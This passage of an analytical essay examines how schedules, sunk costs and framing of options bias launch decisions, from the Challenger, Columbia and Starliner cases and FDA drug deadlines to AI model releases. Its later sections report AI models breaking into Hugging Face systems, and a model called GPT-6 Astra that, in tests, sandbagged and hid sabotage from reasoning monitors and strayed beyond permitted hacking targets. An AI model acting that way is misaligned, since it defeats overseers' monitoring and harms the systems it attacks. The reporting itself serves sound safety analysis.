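The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the schedule was partly responsible. NASA had promised to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by a set date, which the board called an "artificial requirement". One of the board's members, writing on SpaceRef, recalled that NASA staff had received a screen saver about the target. Managers had also grown used to foam loss. Cameras had recorded it on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images, and the shuttles had always come home. That experience might have persuaded them to continue even if there had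 been no deadline.

Once Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing. The accident investigation board found that the engineers had to prove the damage was dangerous, and they needed the photographs to do that. This reversed the usual requirement to prove that a flight is safe.

### Starliner: keeping the crew off

NASA handled inconclusive evidence differently in 2024. In June, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two astronauts to the space station for a test flight planned to last about eight days. Five thrusters failed during the approach, though four later recovered, and helium leaked from the propulsion system. After weeks of tests, Boeing was confident that it could bring the astronauts home, but NASA's engineers still did not know how much they could use the thrusters before the thrusters lost power. On 24 August NASA (2024) announced that Starliner would return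 empty, citing "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence".

Ten days earlier, officials had explained what had changed since the shuttle accidents. SpacePolicyOnline's *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions* reports that programme managers used to decide almost alone. NASA had since given independent authority to its chief engineer, chief of safety and chief medical officer, who had their own people on the teams studying Starliner. It also had a formal procedure for analysing and ruling on dissenting opinions. Russ DeLoach, the safety chief, said he was focused on "combating organizational silence" and accepted that this could slow things down. Officials had working dates for the final review but would not hold it until they had processed the data.

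They also had a good, clear alternative, which made it easier to say no. The astronauts were safe on the station and could come home on a SpaceX capsule in February.

In September 2024, NASA officials quoted in The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) called the decision unanimous and denied that there had been yelling in the meetings. An independent team that later interviewed 66 people was told there had been. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), some of those involved felt that NASA had to prove the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. One compared holding an opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill".

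Thirty-eight years after Challenger, and despite the reforms, the burden of proof had again shifted to the doubters, but this time they prevailed. The independent authorities may have made the difference, though the seats on the SpaceX capsule and the memory of two lost crews must have helped. We can't tell from one decision which mattered most.

Starliner's safe landing without its crew doesn't prove that the caution was unnecessary. A thruster on the crew capsule failed during the descent, and investigators found that any crew on board would have died if the one remaining backup had also failed.

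NASA had been less cautious about launching the astronauts. It accepted the risk of thruster trouble without determining whether the thrusters could overheat, although some had failed on both earlier test flights. For 41 months of the five years before the launch, a scheduled launch date was within six months. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes the investigators' conclusion that "persistent proximity to launch" had caused stress and fatigue and limited work to reduce risk. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026).

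Postponing a launch therefore may not relieve the pressure. If the new date is always a few months away, there is never a good time to start a slow job such as redesigning a part. The schedule was again only part of the explanation, as NASA admitted that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) prints Boeing's full response, in which the company said it had made substantial technical progress and significant cultural changes since the flight.

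### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Accident inquiries examine decisions that went wrong, so researchers who want to know whether deadlines usually make decisions worse need a large set that also includes good ones. Drug approvals are one such set. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

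Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. According to the trade magazine MM+M, the study found that the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the last two months before a deadline since 1993, and that 14% of them later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that many approvals came "right up against the deadline".

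The FDA disagreed, according to the headline of Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* Its staff disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal, and the researchers published a correction. The percentages above are from the original version and represent only about 14 drugs in one group and six or seven in the other, so moving a few drugs between groups could change the comparison a lot. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published a new analysis in the *American Journal of Political Science*. They again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later.

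This pattern could arise even if deadlines did no harm. Difficult applications take longer to review, so more of them will still be undecided as the deadline approaches, and the drugs involved may be riskier whenever the FDA approves them. Drugs approved soon after a deadline are a better comparison than drugs approved early, because their applications should be at least as difficult as those approved just before the deadline.

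Unlike a launch date, an FDA deadline commits the agency to a decision, which can be a rejection, and the drug does not go on sale if the agency misses the deadline. If reviewers still approve more unsafe drugs as the deadline approaches, then time pressure can weaken scrutiny even when approval is not the default.

None of this shows that the deadlines did more harm than good, since patients also benefit from getting effective drugs sooner. Carpenter and colleagues thought the FDA could review drugs as quickly without the added risk by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as Psychiatric Times quotes them. A lab could similarly hire more testers, or bring them in before training ends.

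### Launch dates at AI labs

The public evidence about launch dates at AI labs comes mostly from employees who spoke to journalists anonymously. These employees may have been closer to the decisions than anyone else willing to talk, but people who are content with a launch have less reason to contact a journalist.

The best-known account concerns the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, *The Washington Post* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and that the safety team had felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks. The team had about a week for the tests, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper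 that the team had completed them but that the company was rethinking how it ran them.

OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which its safety framework allowed release. The tests therefore gave no reason to cancel, and the launch party does not prove that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result. But people had committed to the date before anyone knew the test results, and a team in that position has to deliver any bad news to colleagues expecting to celebrate.

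In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the process. Some testers had less than a week to test a model that the company hoped to release soon. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness and that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation could well make up for much of the lost time, but mainly in finding dangers that testers already know to look for.

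Google's release of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 was different, because the company seems to have made an explicit decision. *Bloomberg*, which spoke to 18 current and former employees and saw internal documents, reported that one employee had called Bard worse than useless and asked colleagues not to launch it. Reviewers on Google's responsible AI team judged it was not ready. According to *Bloomberg*, Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with more safeguards. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

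If Gennai is right, senior people heard the objection to launching Bard and approved the launch anyway, so it didn't ship simply because nobody intervened. They were also under pressure from ChatGPT, which had become hugely popular over the winter, and such competition can lead to a launch whatever the default is.

In 2026, labs showed they could interrupt their own schedules. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August and that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had commercial reasons to keep going. But they paused only after their models had taken unauthorised actions, including OpenAI models that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Someone who wants to stop can point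 to such an incident, and Thiokol's engineers had none to point to. The pauses also applied to training, and a lab could treat its launch dates quite differently.

### If everyone stayed silent, would the model ship?

The default is what happens if nobody acts, not even the people whose approval the procedure requires. If the model would still ship, the default is release, even if the lab calls its meeting an approval meeting.

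Whether release is the default can change as the launch date approaches. In early January 1986, Challenger could not have launched if nobody had acted, because Thiokol had not yet signed its certificate. By the afternoon of 27 January, it would launch unless someone objected. The time to check whether release is the default is therefore after the last required signature. A lab has the same problem if its safety team approves one version of a model and the engineers then keep training it. Unless the approval lapses when the model changes, nobody has to approve the version that users will get.

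A required signature may also be a formality. Late on 27 January, Thiokol's management signed a recommendation to launch, although its engineers had advised against it. Outsiders can learn more by asking whether the people who must sign have ever refused, whether the date then moved, and what happens if the tests are inconclusive. Where a lab must present a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use), an inconclusive result should count against release.

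OpenAI has already made pausing the default when a concern about a model in training goes unresolved. According to Nolan, its new monitoring tools alert the safety and security teams to worrying behaviour by a model, and the system pauses automatically if the teams cannot resolve the alert within 30 minutes. Nobody has to argue for the pause or prove that the model is dangerous. Under a similar rule for releases, a launch date would lapse if a tester's concern were still unresolved on that date.

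## Does money already spent on a model push it towards release?

Money that a lab has already spent on a model is no reason to release it, because the lab cannot get the money back whatever it decides. In experiments, many people still give weight to such sunk costs. Release reviews may be especially prone to this bias, because a lab spends most of the money before it sees the last safety results. But the experimental results are mixed, and some of the apparent effect may come from a wish to finish something that is almost done.

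### Costs that every option shares

Suppose a lab has spent $1 billion training a candidate model. Releasing it would bring in an extra $300 million before a successor arrives and cause an expected $350 million in harm.

| $ million | Release the candidate | Keep the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | –1,000 | –1,000 |
| Extra revenue | +300 | 0 |
| Expected harm | –350 | 0 |
| Total | –1,050 | –1,000 |

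Release leaves everyone $50 million worse off in total. If *C* is the training cost, and *B* and *p* × *H* are again the benefit and expected harm of release, the difference between the two options is:

(*B* – *p* × *H* – *C*) – (–*C*) = *B* – *p* × *H*

The training cost cancels out, so the answer would be the same if the lab had spent $10 million or $10 billion. The table already includes the $300 million that release would bring in, so a manager who objected that release recovers that much of the budget and cancelling recovers nothing would not be giving an additional reason to release.

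People argue publicly that a project should continue because money has already been spent on it. In 1981 one US senator said that ending a waterway project after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer quote the remark in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) but accept that the project's supporters may have had other motives.

Some costs that look sunk still depend on whether the lab releases the model. If cancelling it meant refunding $80 million to business partners, release would become the better option by $30 million. The lab may also not pay for all the harm. If $250 million of it fell on other people, release would earn the lab $200 million, which might be reason enough to go ahead. Outsiders who see a lab release an expensive, risky model therefore can't conclude that the money already spent influenced the decision.

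### The nearly finished plane

Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar. A rival had just begun selling one that was faster and far more economical. When the project had a $10 million budget and was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students (85%) would spend the last 10%. When an employee had only suggested the idea, 10 of 60 (17%) would spend $1 million on it. Students might have assumed that a $1 million plane would be shoddy, so Arkes and Blumer raised the price to $10 million for another group, and 10 of 60 again said yes.

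Neither comparison isolates the effect of past spending, because the versions also differ in what the new money buys. In the first version, $1 million finishes a $10 million plane. In the second and third, $1 million buys a $1 million plane and $10 million buys a $10 million plane, respectively. Someone who ignored sunk costs could still think the first offer was the best value, even if the rival's plane made it a bad investment.

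Another of their questions has a similar weakness. It asked students to imagine they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another on the same weekend, and expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Of 61 students, 54% chose the $100 trip. But in a version where a radio station gave away the choice of trips, so they had paid nothing, 51% chose the more expensive one. Students may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality.

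Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment, which avoids that problem. They randomly gave some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used an average of 4.1 tickets, compared with 3.3 for those who had paid less. Over the last five plays, there was no clear difference. The sample was small (54 people), and the early difference was statistically significant only because Arkes and Blumer tested for an effect in one direction.

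Past spending could also affect how reviewers judge a model. Students considering a nearly finished plane put its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 among those considering the new proposal. If safety reviewers made a similar error, they would underestimate the candidate's risk, even if nobody mentioned the training cost. However, the students' higher estimate may have been reasonable, because the plane was already 90% built and the proposal was only an idea.

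Sunk costs can also favour keeping the current model. In another scenario, students decided whether their imaginary printing company should buy a superior press from a bankrupt competitor for $10,000. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% would buy the press. Only 53% would buy it if the company had just spent that money on a different press, although the new one would be just as big an improvement. A lab that has recently launched an expensive model might likewise be reluctant to replace it.

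### Why a past loss can make a gamble attractive

Arkes and Blumer explain the effect partly with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who still feels an earlier loss will therefore be less bothered by adding to it and more attracted to a chance to reduce it.

The training example can show how this might reverse a decision. Let the expected harm of $350 million be a 25% chance of harm costing $1.4 billion. Suppose the people deciding feel a gain of *x* million dollars as √*x* and a loss of *x* million as –2√*x*. If they have put the training cost behind them, release offers a 75% chance of gaining 300 and a 25% chance of losing 1,100:

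0.75 × √300 – 0.25 × 2√1,100 ≈ –3.6

Keeping the current model scores zero, so they hold the candidate back. If they still feel the $1 billion as a loss, release will leave them either 700 or 2,100 down:

–0.75 × 2√700 – 0.25 × 2√2,100 ≈ –62.6

Keeping the current model now scores –2√1,000, or about –63.2, so the lab releases the candidate, even though the future consequences are the same. The result depends on how sharply the curve bends. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated a much gentler curve, which raises *x* to the power of 0.88, and with that curve the lab would hold the candidate back in both cases.

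Arkes and Blumer thought people also wanted to avoid looking wasteful. Arkes tested this in 1996 with a story about a company that had spent $40,000 on a tent project and was 90% finished when a competitor brought out something better and cheaper. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* reports that 88% of participants chose to finish the project when the company could instead sell the materials for $5,000 as scrap, compared with 66% when a roofer would pay the same amount and use them. A later version of the same work, *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, reports that this result replicated and that participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

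### Does it matter who chose the project?

Psychologists use "escalation of commitment" for continuing or adding to a failing course of action because of what one has invested in it. In the 1976 experiment that made the idea famous, Barry Staw asked 240 students to manage an imaginary company's money. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that another executive had chosen. All the students then saw how the divisions had performed and split another $20 million between the two. Students gave the most to a failing division when they had picked it themselves. Every student started with $10 million already spent, so the experiment tested the effect of responsibility for the first choice, not the effect of the amount spent.

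Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 online participants. On average, participants gave the following amounts to the division that had received the first investment:

| $ million out of 20 | Participant made the first choice | Somebody else made it |
|---|---|---|
| Division had done well | 11.5 | 9.0 |
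| Division had done badly | 8.4 | 7.0 |

As in Staw's 1976 study, people gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, which suggests some loyalty to their own judgement. But they did not spend more to rescue a failed choice. They gave less after bad results than after good ones, the opposite of Staw's finding, and the extra money for their own choice was no greater when it had failed. Even people who had picked a failing division gave it less than half of the new money.

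Two other replications offer less support. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into the more successful division. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a catalogue entry on attempts to repeat Staw's study, also lists a 2022 replication with mixed results. Staw's original experiment is no longer strong evidence that an executive who championed a model would judge it more kindly than a newcomer would, though this may well be true.

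### Money spent or nearness to completion?

A project that is 90% complete has usually used most of its budget, so many experiments raised spending and completion together. In 1993 Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the two and found that completion, not spending, seemed to keep people investing in a research project. They followed up in *Too Close to Quit* (1998) with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and MBA students. Completion again strongly affected willingness to invest, and there was no sign of the usual sunk cost effect.

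Unlike past spending, being close to completion can be a good reason to continue. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and will return $900 million. It isn't worth starting, but once the company has spent $950 million, the last $50 million buys the whole return. Wanting to finish leads people into a mistake only if they accept a return smaller than the remaining cost.

Reviews of the research do find an effect of past spending. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) covered more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment more after spending money and time. Across 98 estimates from research published between 1976 and 2013, the sunk cost effect was clearly present and was especially large among students and young people. Knowing some economics did not reliably reduce it. But if the original experiments did not separate the effect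 of spending from that of completion, combining their results does not separate them either.

Experiments with real stakes have had mixed results. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to swap it for a plainly better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. People's general attachment to things they own accounted for about a third of the effect, so sunk costs could explain much of the rest. But Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the reverse of the usual bias when people had to decide whether to continue a project, as larger past costs made them less willing to go on. The same participants showed the usual bias in imaginary scenarios.

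Expertise may explain some of the disagreement. In 1990 Garland and two colleagues found no sunk cost effect among petroleum geologists deciding whether to keep drilling after a series of dry wells. A dry well costs money, but it also gives geologists evidence about the oilfield. Similarly, engineers who have spent three times the budget trying to correct a model's behaviour have learned that the fault is hard to fix, which is a reason to stop.

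### Companies that find it hard to stop

In 2002 Jeffrey Schmidt and Roger Calantone published an experiment in which business people decided, stage by stage, whether to continue developing a failing product. Those who had started the project were more willing to continue than those who had taken it over, though both saw the same results. Commitment was also higher for highly innovative products. William Boulding and colleagues tested replacing the decision-maker as one remedy.

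In drug development, as in model development, the most important tests come late. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein (2004) studied 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Firms that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established firms to move a drug from the first phase of trials to the second, but their second-phase results were worse and their drugs were less likely to win approval. This pattern was stronger among inexperienced firms with plenty of cash.

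Guedj and Scharfstein blame managers who did not want to give up their firm's only promising drug. This differs from the sunk cost problem because those managers feared for the company's future and perhaps their jobs. Established firms had other drugs to turn to. A large AI lab with several models in development is more like an established firm, while a start-up with one model might find it much harder to cancel that model.

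The best field evidence on sunk costs themselves comes from company takeovers. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studies deals in which the buyer agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between the agreement and the completion of the deal, the buyer ended up paying more, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the business. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these cost changes made firms 8% to 9% less likely to sell the business later. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in charge, so Guenzel attributes it to individuals. It appeared even among experienced people with large sums at stake, but it was modest, and keeping a business differs from releasing a product.

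Managers may also protect a harmful product without thinking about what it cost. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong asked groups to play the directors of a company selling a dangerous drug. None of the 57 groups given the ordinary version of the exercise would withdraw the drug, and 79% took steps to keep it on sale. Armstrong attributes this to the managerial role. The exercise did not vary past spending. The drug was already on the market, so the groups were defending the equivalent of a model already released.

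### The last review of a finished model

A lab pays for a large new model's computing power, data and engineers long before it can test the final version. Tests of earlier versions can reveal some problems in advance, but the last safety review needs a nearly finished model. If people dislike abandoning nearly complete work, they will feel that reluctance most strongly at this review.

The comparison with an unfinished plane is imperfect. Most experiments on escalation test whether people will invest more, whereas a lab with a trained model is deciding whether to use something it has already paid for, like a theatregoer with a ticket. The effect of past payments on such decisions tends to fade over time, as it did with the theatre tickets, but a release review may come too soon after training for that to help. If testers find a serious fault and engineers want another $50 million to fix it,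 the decision becomes more like the one about the plane.

Cancelling a model may also feel less wasteful than scrapping a plane. A lab can often use an unreleased model for its own research or to help train a successor, just as the roofer could use the tent materials. If the lab would do so whether or not it released the model, the value of that use is the same either way, like the training cost, and doesn't bear on the release decision. Internal deployment also has risks, which the lab should count in the same way. If a successor is only weeks away, releasing the candidate brings in less revenue, the team has another launch to look forward to, and much of what they learned from training the candidate will still be useful.

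Reputation is a harder case because people may gain from persisting. Umphres (2020) reports experiments in which 2,754 US adults rated decision-makers as more competent, warm and confident if they escalated after an earlier investment. When there had been no earlier investment, people who declined to invest got better ratings. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) tested whether escalation also signals trustworthiness in three experiments with 3,888 people, and concludes that people who escalate are both "trusted and trustworthy". An executive who expects colleagues or investors to react this way has a forward-looking reason to release an expensive model, though a release that may help the executive's career may still be bad for the lab or its users.

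The public accounts of the April 2025 GPT-4o update and of Google's Bard cite encouraging test results, users' reactions and competition, and do not show that sunk costs decided either release. OpenAI also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after training it, so spending a lot on a model does not guarantee its release. OpenAI reportedly kept the March version of GPT-4o for its technical gains, which were a future benefit to users, but a team unwilling to waste its work might have made the same choice.

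Labs could look for the effect in their own records by adapting Guenzel's method. Computing prices sometimes change during a training run for reasons unrelated to the model, which can make the model unexpectedly expensive. If a lab accepted weaker safety results from such models, sunk costs would be a likely explanation.

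## How does the list of options change the choice?

A committee can only pick an option that somebody has thought of, so whoever draws up the list has some influence over the result. In many organisations the list has one entry, a proposed launch, and the committee decides whether to approve it. Refusing would leave the current model in service, but often nobody at the meeting has described that outcome or has the job of defending it.

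### Deciding whether or not to accept one proposal

In *Surprising but true* (1999), the management researcher Paul Nutt examined 356 decisions in medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada, on matters such as new products, equipment and prices. Managers considered several options in fewer than 20% of them. When they did, the decision succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% otherwise.

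In 37% of the cases, managers started from a ready-made idea. One air-conditioning manufacturer accepted another company's offer of a solar heat pump and spent eight years trying to develop a part for it. The chief executive never looked for a different way to heat and cool homes efficiently, and dropped the project only when energy became cheaper.

These figures are weaker evidence about the no-change option than they seem, because Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation put the plan into use and kept using it for two years. A merger counted as a success if the companies completed it, and a new information system counted as a failure if the organisation kept the old one. By that measure, managers who carefully examined a bad proposal and turned it down had failed. The study suggests that plans last longer when managers have compared them with alternatives, but even that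 is uncertain, because managers who take the time to find several options may also be more careful in other ways.

Nutt's other work is consistent with this. In the popular book *Decisive* (2013), Chip and Dan Heath report that only 29% of the teams in Nutt's 1993 study of 168 decisions considered more than one alternative. They also cite failure rates of 52% for decisions about a single proposal and 32% for the rest. In 2004, Nutt argued that managers stop searching for alternatives too early. Nutt added to the same collection of cases over the years, so these studies probably overlap and are not independent evidence.

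A smaller study, Gemunden and Hauschildt's *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions* (1985), reports a much larger difference. It examined 83 decisions that one company's managers made over a year and a half. Eight years later, the same managers rated each decision as very good, satisfactory or poor. The odds of a "very good" rating were 16.7 times higher with three options than with two, according to the blogger nishio's summary in *Quantity of choices and quality of decision making*.

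Another blog post, *How to make better decisions*, seems to describe the same study but reports a sixfold improvement from considering two alternatives instead of one. The bloggers may have counted options differently, since a yes-or-no proposal can count as one option (the plan) or two (the plan and refusing it).

Both figures are very imprecise because they come from 83 decisions at one company. The managers also rated their own decisions from memory. Only four decisions had four options, and these turned out worse, but all four concerned complicated problems. A problem's difficulty could affect both how many options managers find and how well the decision turns out.

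### Four experiments on options and wording

Researchers can isolate the effect of a list of options by giving similar people different lists for the same problem. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) asked 150 students whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. When the alternative was "Not buy", 75% chose to buy it, compared with 55% when the alternative was to keep the $14.99 for other purchases. The students presumably knew that they would keep any money they did not spend, but many seem not to have thought about what else it could buy.

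In another experiment from the same paper, students chose between a $1,000 stereo and a $700 one. Reminding them that the cheaper stereo would leave them $300 raised the share who chose it from 66% to 87%. Thinking harder about the choice did little to replace the reminder. When students first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each stereo, the reminder still raised the share from 70% to 86%.

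Later studies found a smaller effect. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments and found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.16 without the original experiments. At the lower estimate, a reminder would cut the share of DVD buyers from 75% to about 69%, rather than to the 55% found originally.

The description "Do not release" also leaves out what the lab would do instead. A lab that keeps its current model could have the launch team fix the candidate model's faults, or use the computing power for its existing customers. Adding these plans to the description might win the option a few more votes, but it would rarely reverse a clear majority.

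People also tend to choose an option more often when it falls between two others. Itamar Simonson showed this in 1989 by asking students to choose between products that were each better in one respect and worse in another. A product gained share when Simonson added a more extreme one that put it in the middle. In an experiment that Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When the list also included a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 model and 22% chose the cheapest.

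Simonson found that the middle option appealed more to students who expected to justify their choices to others, as release committees usually must. A middle option is easy to defend because it gives each side something. A 2016 meta-analysis by Nico Neumann and colleagues also found that people tend to avoid extremes, although the size of the effect depended on how researchers designed the choice.

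In 1993 Eldar Shafir tested whether people decide differently when asked to reject an option instead of choosing one. Participants imagined deciding a custody case between two parents. One was average in every way. The other had a close relationship with the child and a good income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When Shafir asked one group who should get custody, 64% named the second parent, but 55% of another group named the same parent when he asked who should be denied custody. Shafir argued that people look for merits when they choose and for faults when they reject.

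Shafir's finding has not held up. Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated his eight problems with 1,026 people in 2021. Two problems gave similar results, two gave the opposite result and four showed no effect. The finding is therefore a poor basis for predicting that a lab's answer depends on whether it asks which model to keep or which to drop, even when a candidate model has striking strengths and weaknesses, like the second parent.

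The effect of gain and loss wording has replicated better. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem with more than 6,000 people. Participants were again more willing to choose the certain option when the options were described in lives saved rather than deaths. The effect was still substantial, though about half as large as in the 1981 experiment.

Keeping the current model is usually less risky than releasing the candidate. Reviewers may prefer to keep it if a memo describes the outcomes as users helped, but may be more willing to risk releasing the candidate if the memo describes them as customers lost to a rival. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment gave participants exact probabilities, which release teams rarely have.

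### When every option is a release

Suppose a lab's managers ask a committee to choose between shipping a candidate model now, in two weeks, or with restrictions. Every option leads to a release, so the committee can debate timing and safeguards without discussing whether users should get the model at all.

The numbers below are invented. They show each option's benefit and expected harm compared with keeping the current model.

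| Option | Benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship now | 10 | 16 | –6 |
| Ship in two weeks | 9 | 12 | –3 |
| Ship with restrictions | 6 | 7 | –1 |
| Keep the current model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the committee sees only the first three rows, it will choose restrictions and leave everyone slightly worse off. Even an unbiased committee would make this mistake, because restrictions are the best of the three options. It may well feel it has been cautious, since it rejected two riskier plans.

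Adding the no-change option would let the committee find the right answer, but it would also make the restricted release the middle option between a full release and none. Simonson's results suggest that this could make the restricted release more attractive, especially if the committee is divided and must explain its decision. The committee would therefore benefit from comparing the restricted release directly with the current model and asking what users would gain from the change.

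A delay can also look like a concession without reducing harm. In the table, waiting two weeks reduces the expected harm from 16 to 12, but this assumes that the lab uses the time to find or fix problems. If the lab only moves the date, the harm stays the same and users get the benefit later.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it considered dangerous enough to need new restrictions, and reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for selected users. OpenAI had first said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.

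OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Before it had finished assessing the model, the company was also testing safeguards "so that they are appropriate for a deployment of these capabilities". Starting early was not unreasonable, since good safeguards take time to build, but it meant that preparations for a release were well under way when the final rating arrived.

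On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break into a test version of a web browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests.

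OpenAI launched the model two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

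In OpenAI's tests, when asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a known flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, programs that scan conversations for misuse, and tighter limits on suspicious accounts. But the underlying model is the same for everyone, so someone who got past all these safeguards could use the abilities OpenAI meant to withhold.

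OpenAI's results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, also show how wording can change an impression. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. Forlini added that Astra still complied with 8.5%. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first emphasizes the improvement and the second the remaining risk. The test somewhat overstates Astra's resistance because OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, but OpenAI also tested Astra without the other safeguards that protect the public version.

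### Why OpenAI released it, and what critics replied

OpenAI defended the release mainly by arguing that defenders need powerful tools to find and fix flaws before attackers use them, and that Astra's safeguards covered both misuse by people and harmful actions by the model itself. In a simulated version of the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI had also delayed the release by several weeks to add protections, which is some evidence that it did not treat the launch date as fixed.

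OpenAI also had commercial reasons to restrict the advanced abilities to vetted customers. Forlini reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so the restriction was a safety measure that also supported a product. OpenAI already had a programme for those customers, called Daybreak. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) describes how the programme gained a second tier in August, with a more advanced model for partners. A lab with such a programme can propose a restricted release at short notice, whereas a lab without one may have to choose between releasing everything and waiting.

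Some coverage treated the launch as OpenAI's failure to act on its own warning. According to the headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026), OpenAI released the model "anyway" because it took "years of research and big bets". If that was the reason, the release would be a clear case of sunk-cost reasoning. But OpenAI justifies the release in its safety documents by citing the safeguards, and a company can mention years of work out of pride rather than as a reason to launch.

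A more serious objection is that the restrictions only limited what users could ask for, which does not stop a model from taking harmful actions on its own. To prevent such actions, OpenAI relied on Astra's training and on monitors that read its written reasoning and can pause its work. Yet OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage.

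Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that the test results showed better motives, because Astra might have learned which kinds of cheating get caught. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, thought there was too much uncertainty for companies to call any model their "most aligned", or best at following its developers' intentions. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra went outside its permitted targets in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. The institute could not tell how Astra would behave outside a simulation, because the model's output often included remarks that the exercise might be simulated.

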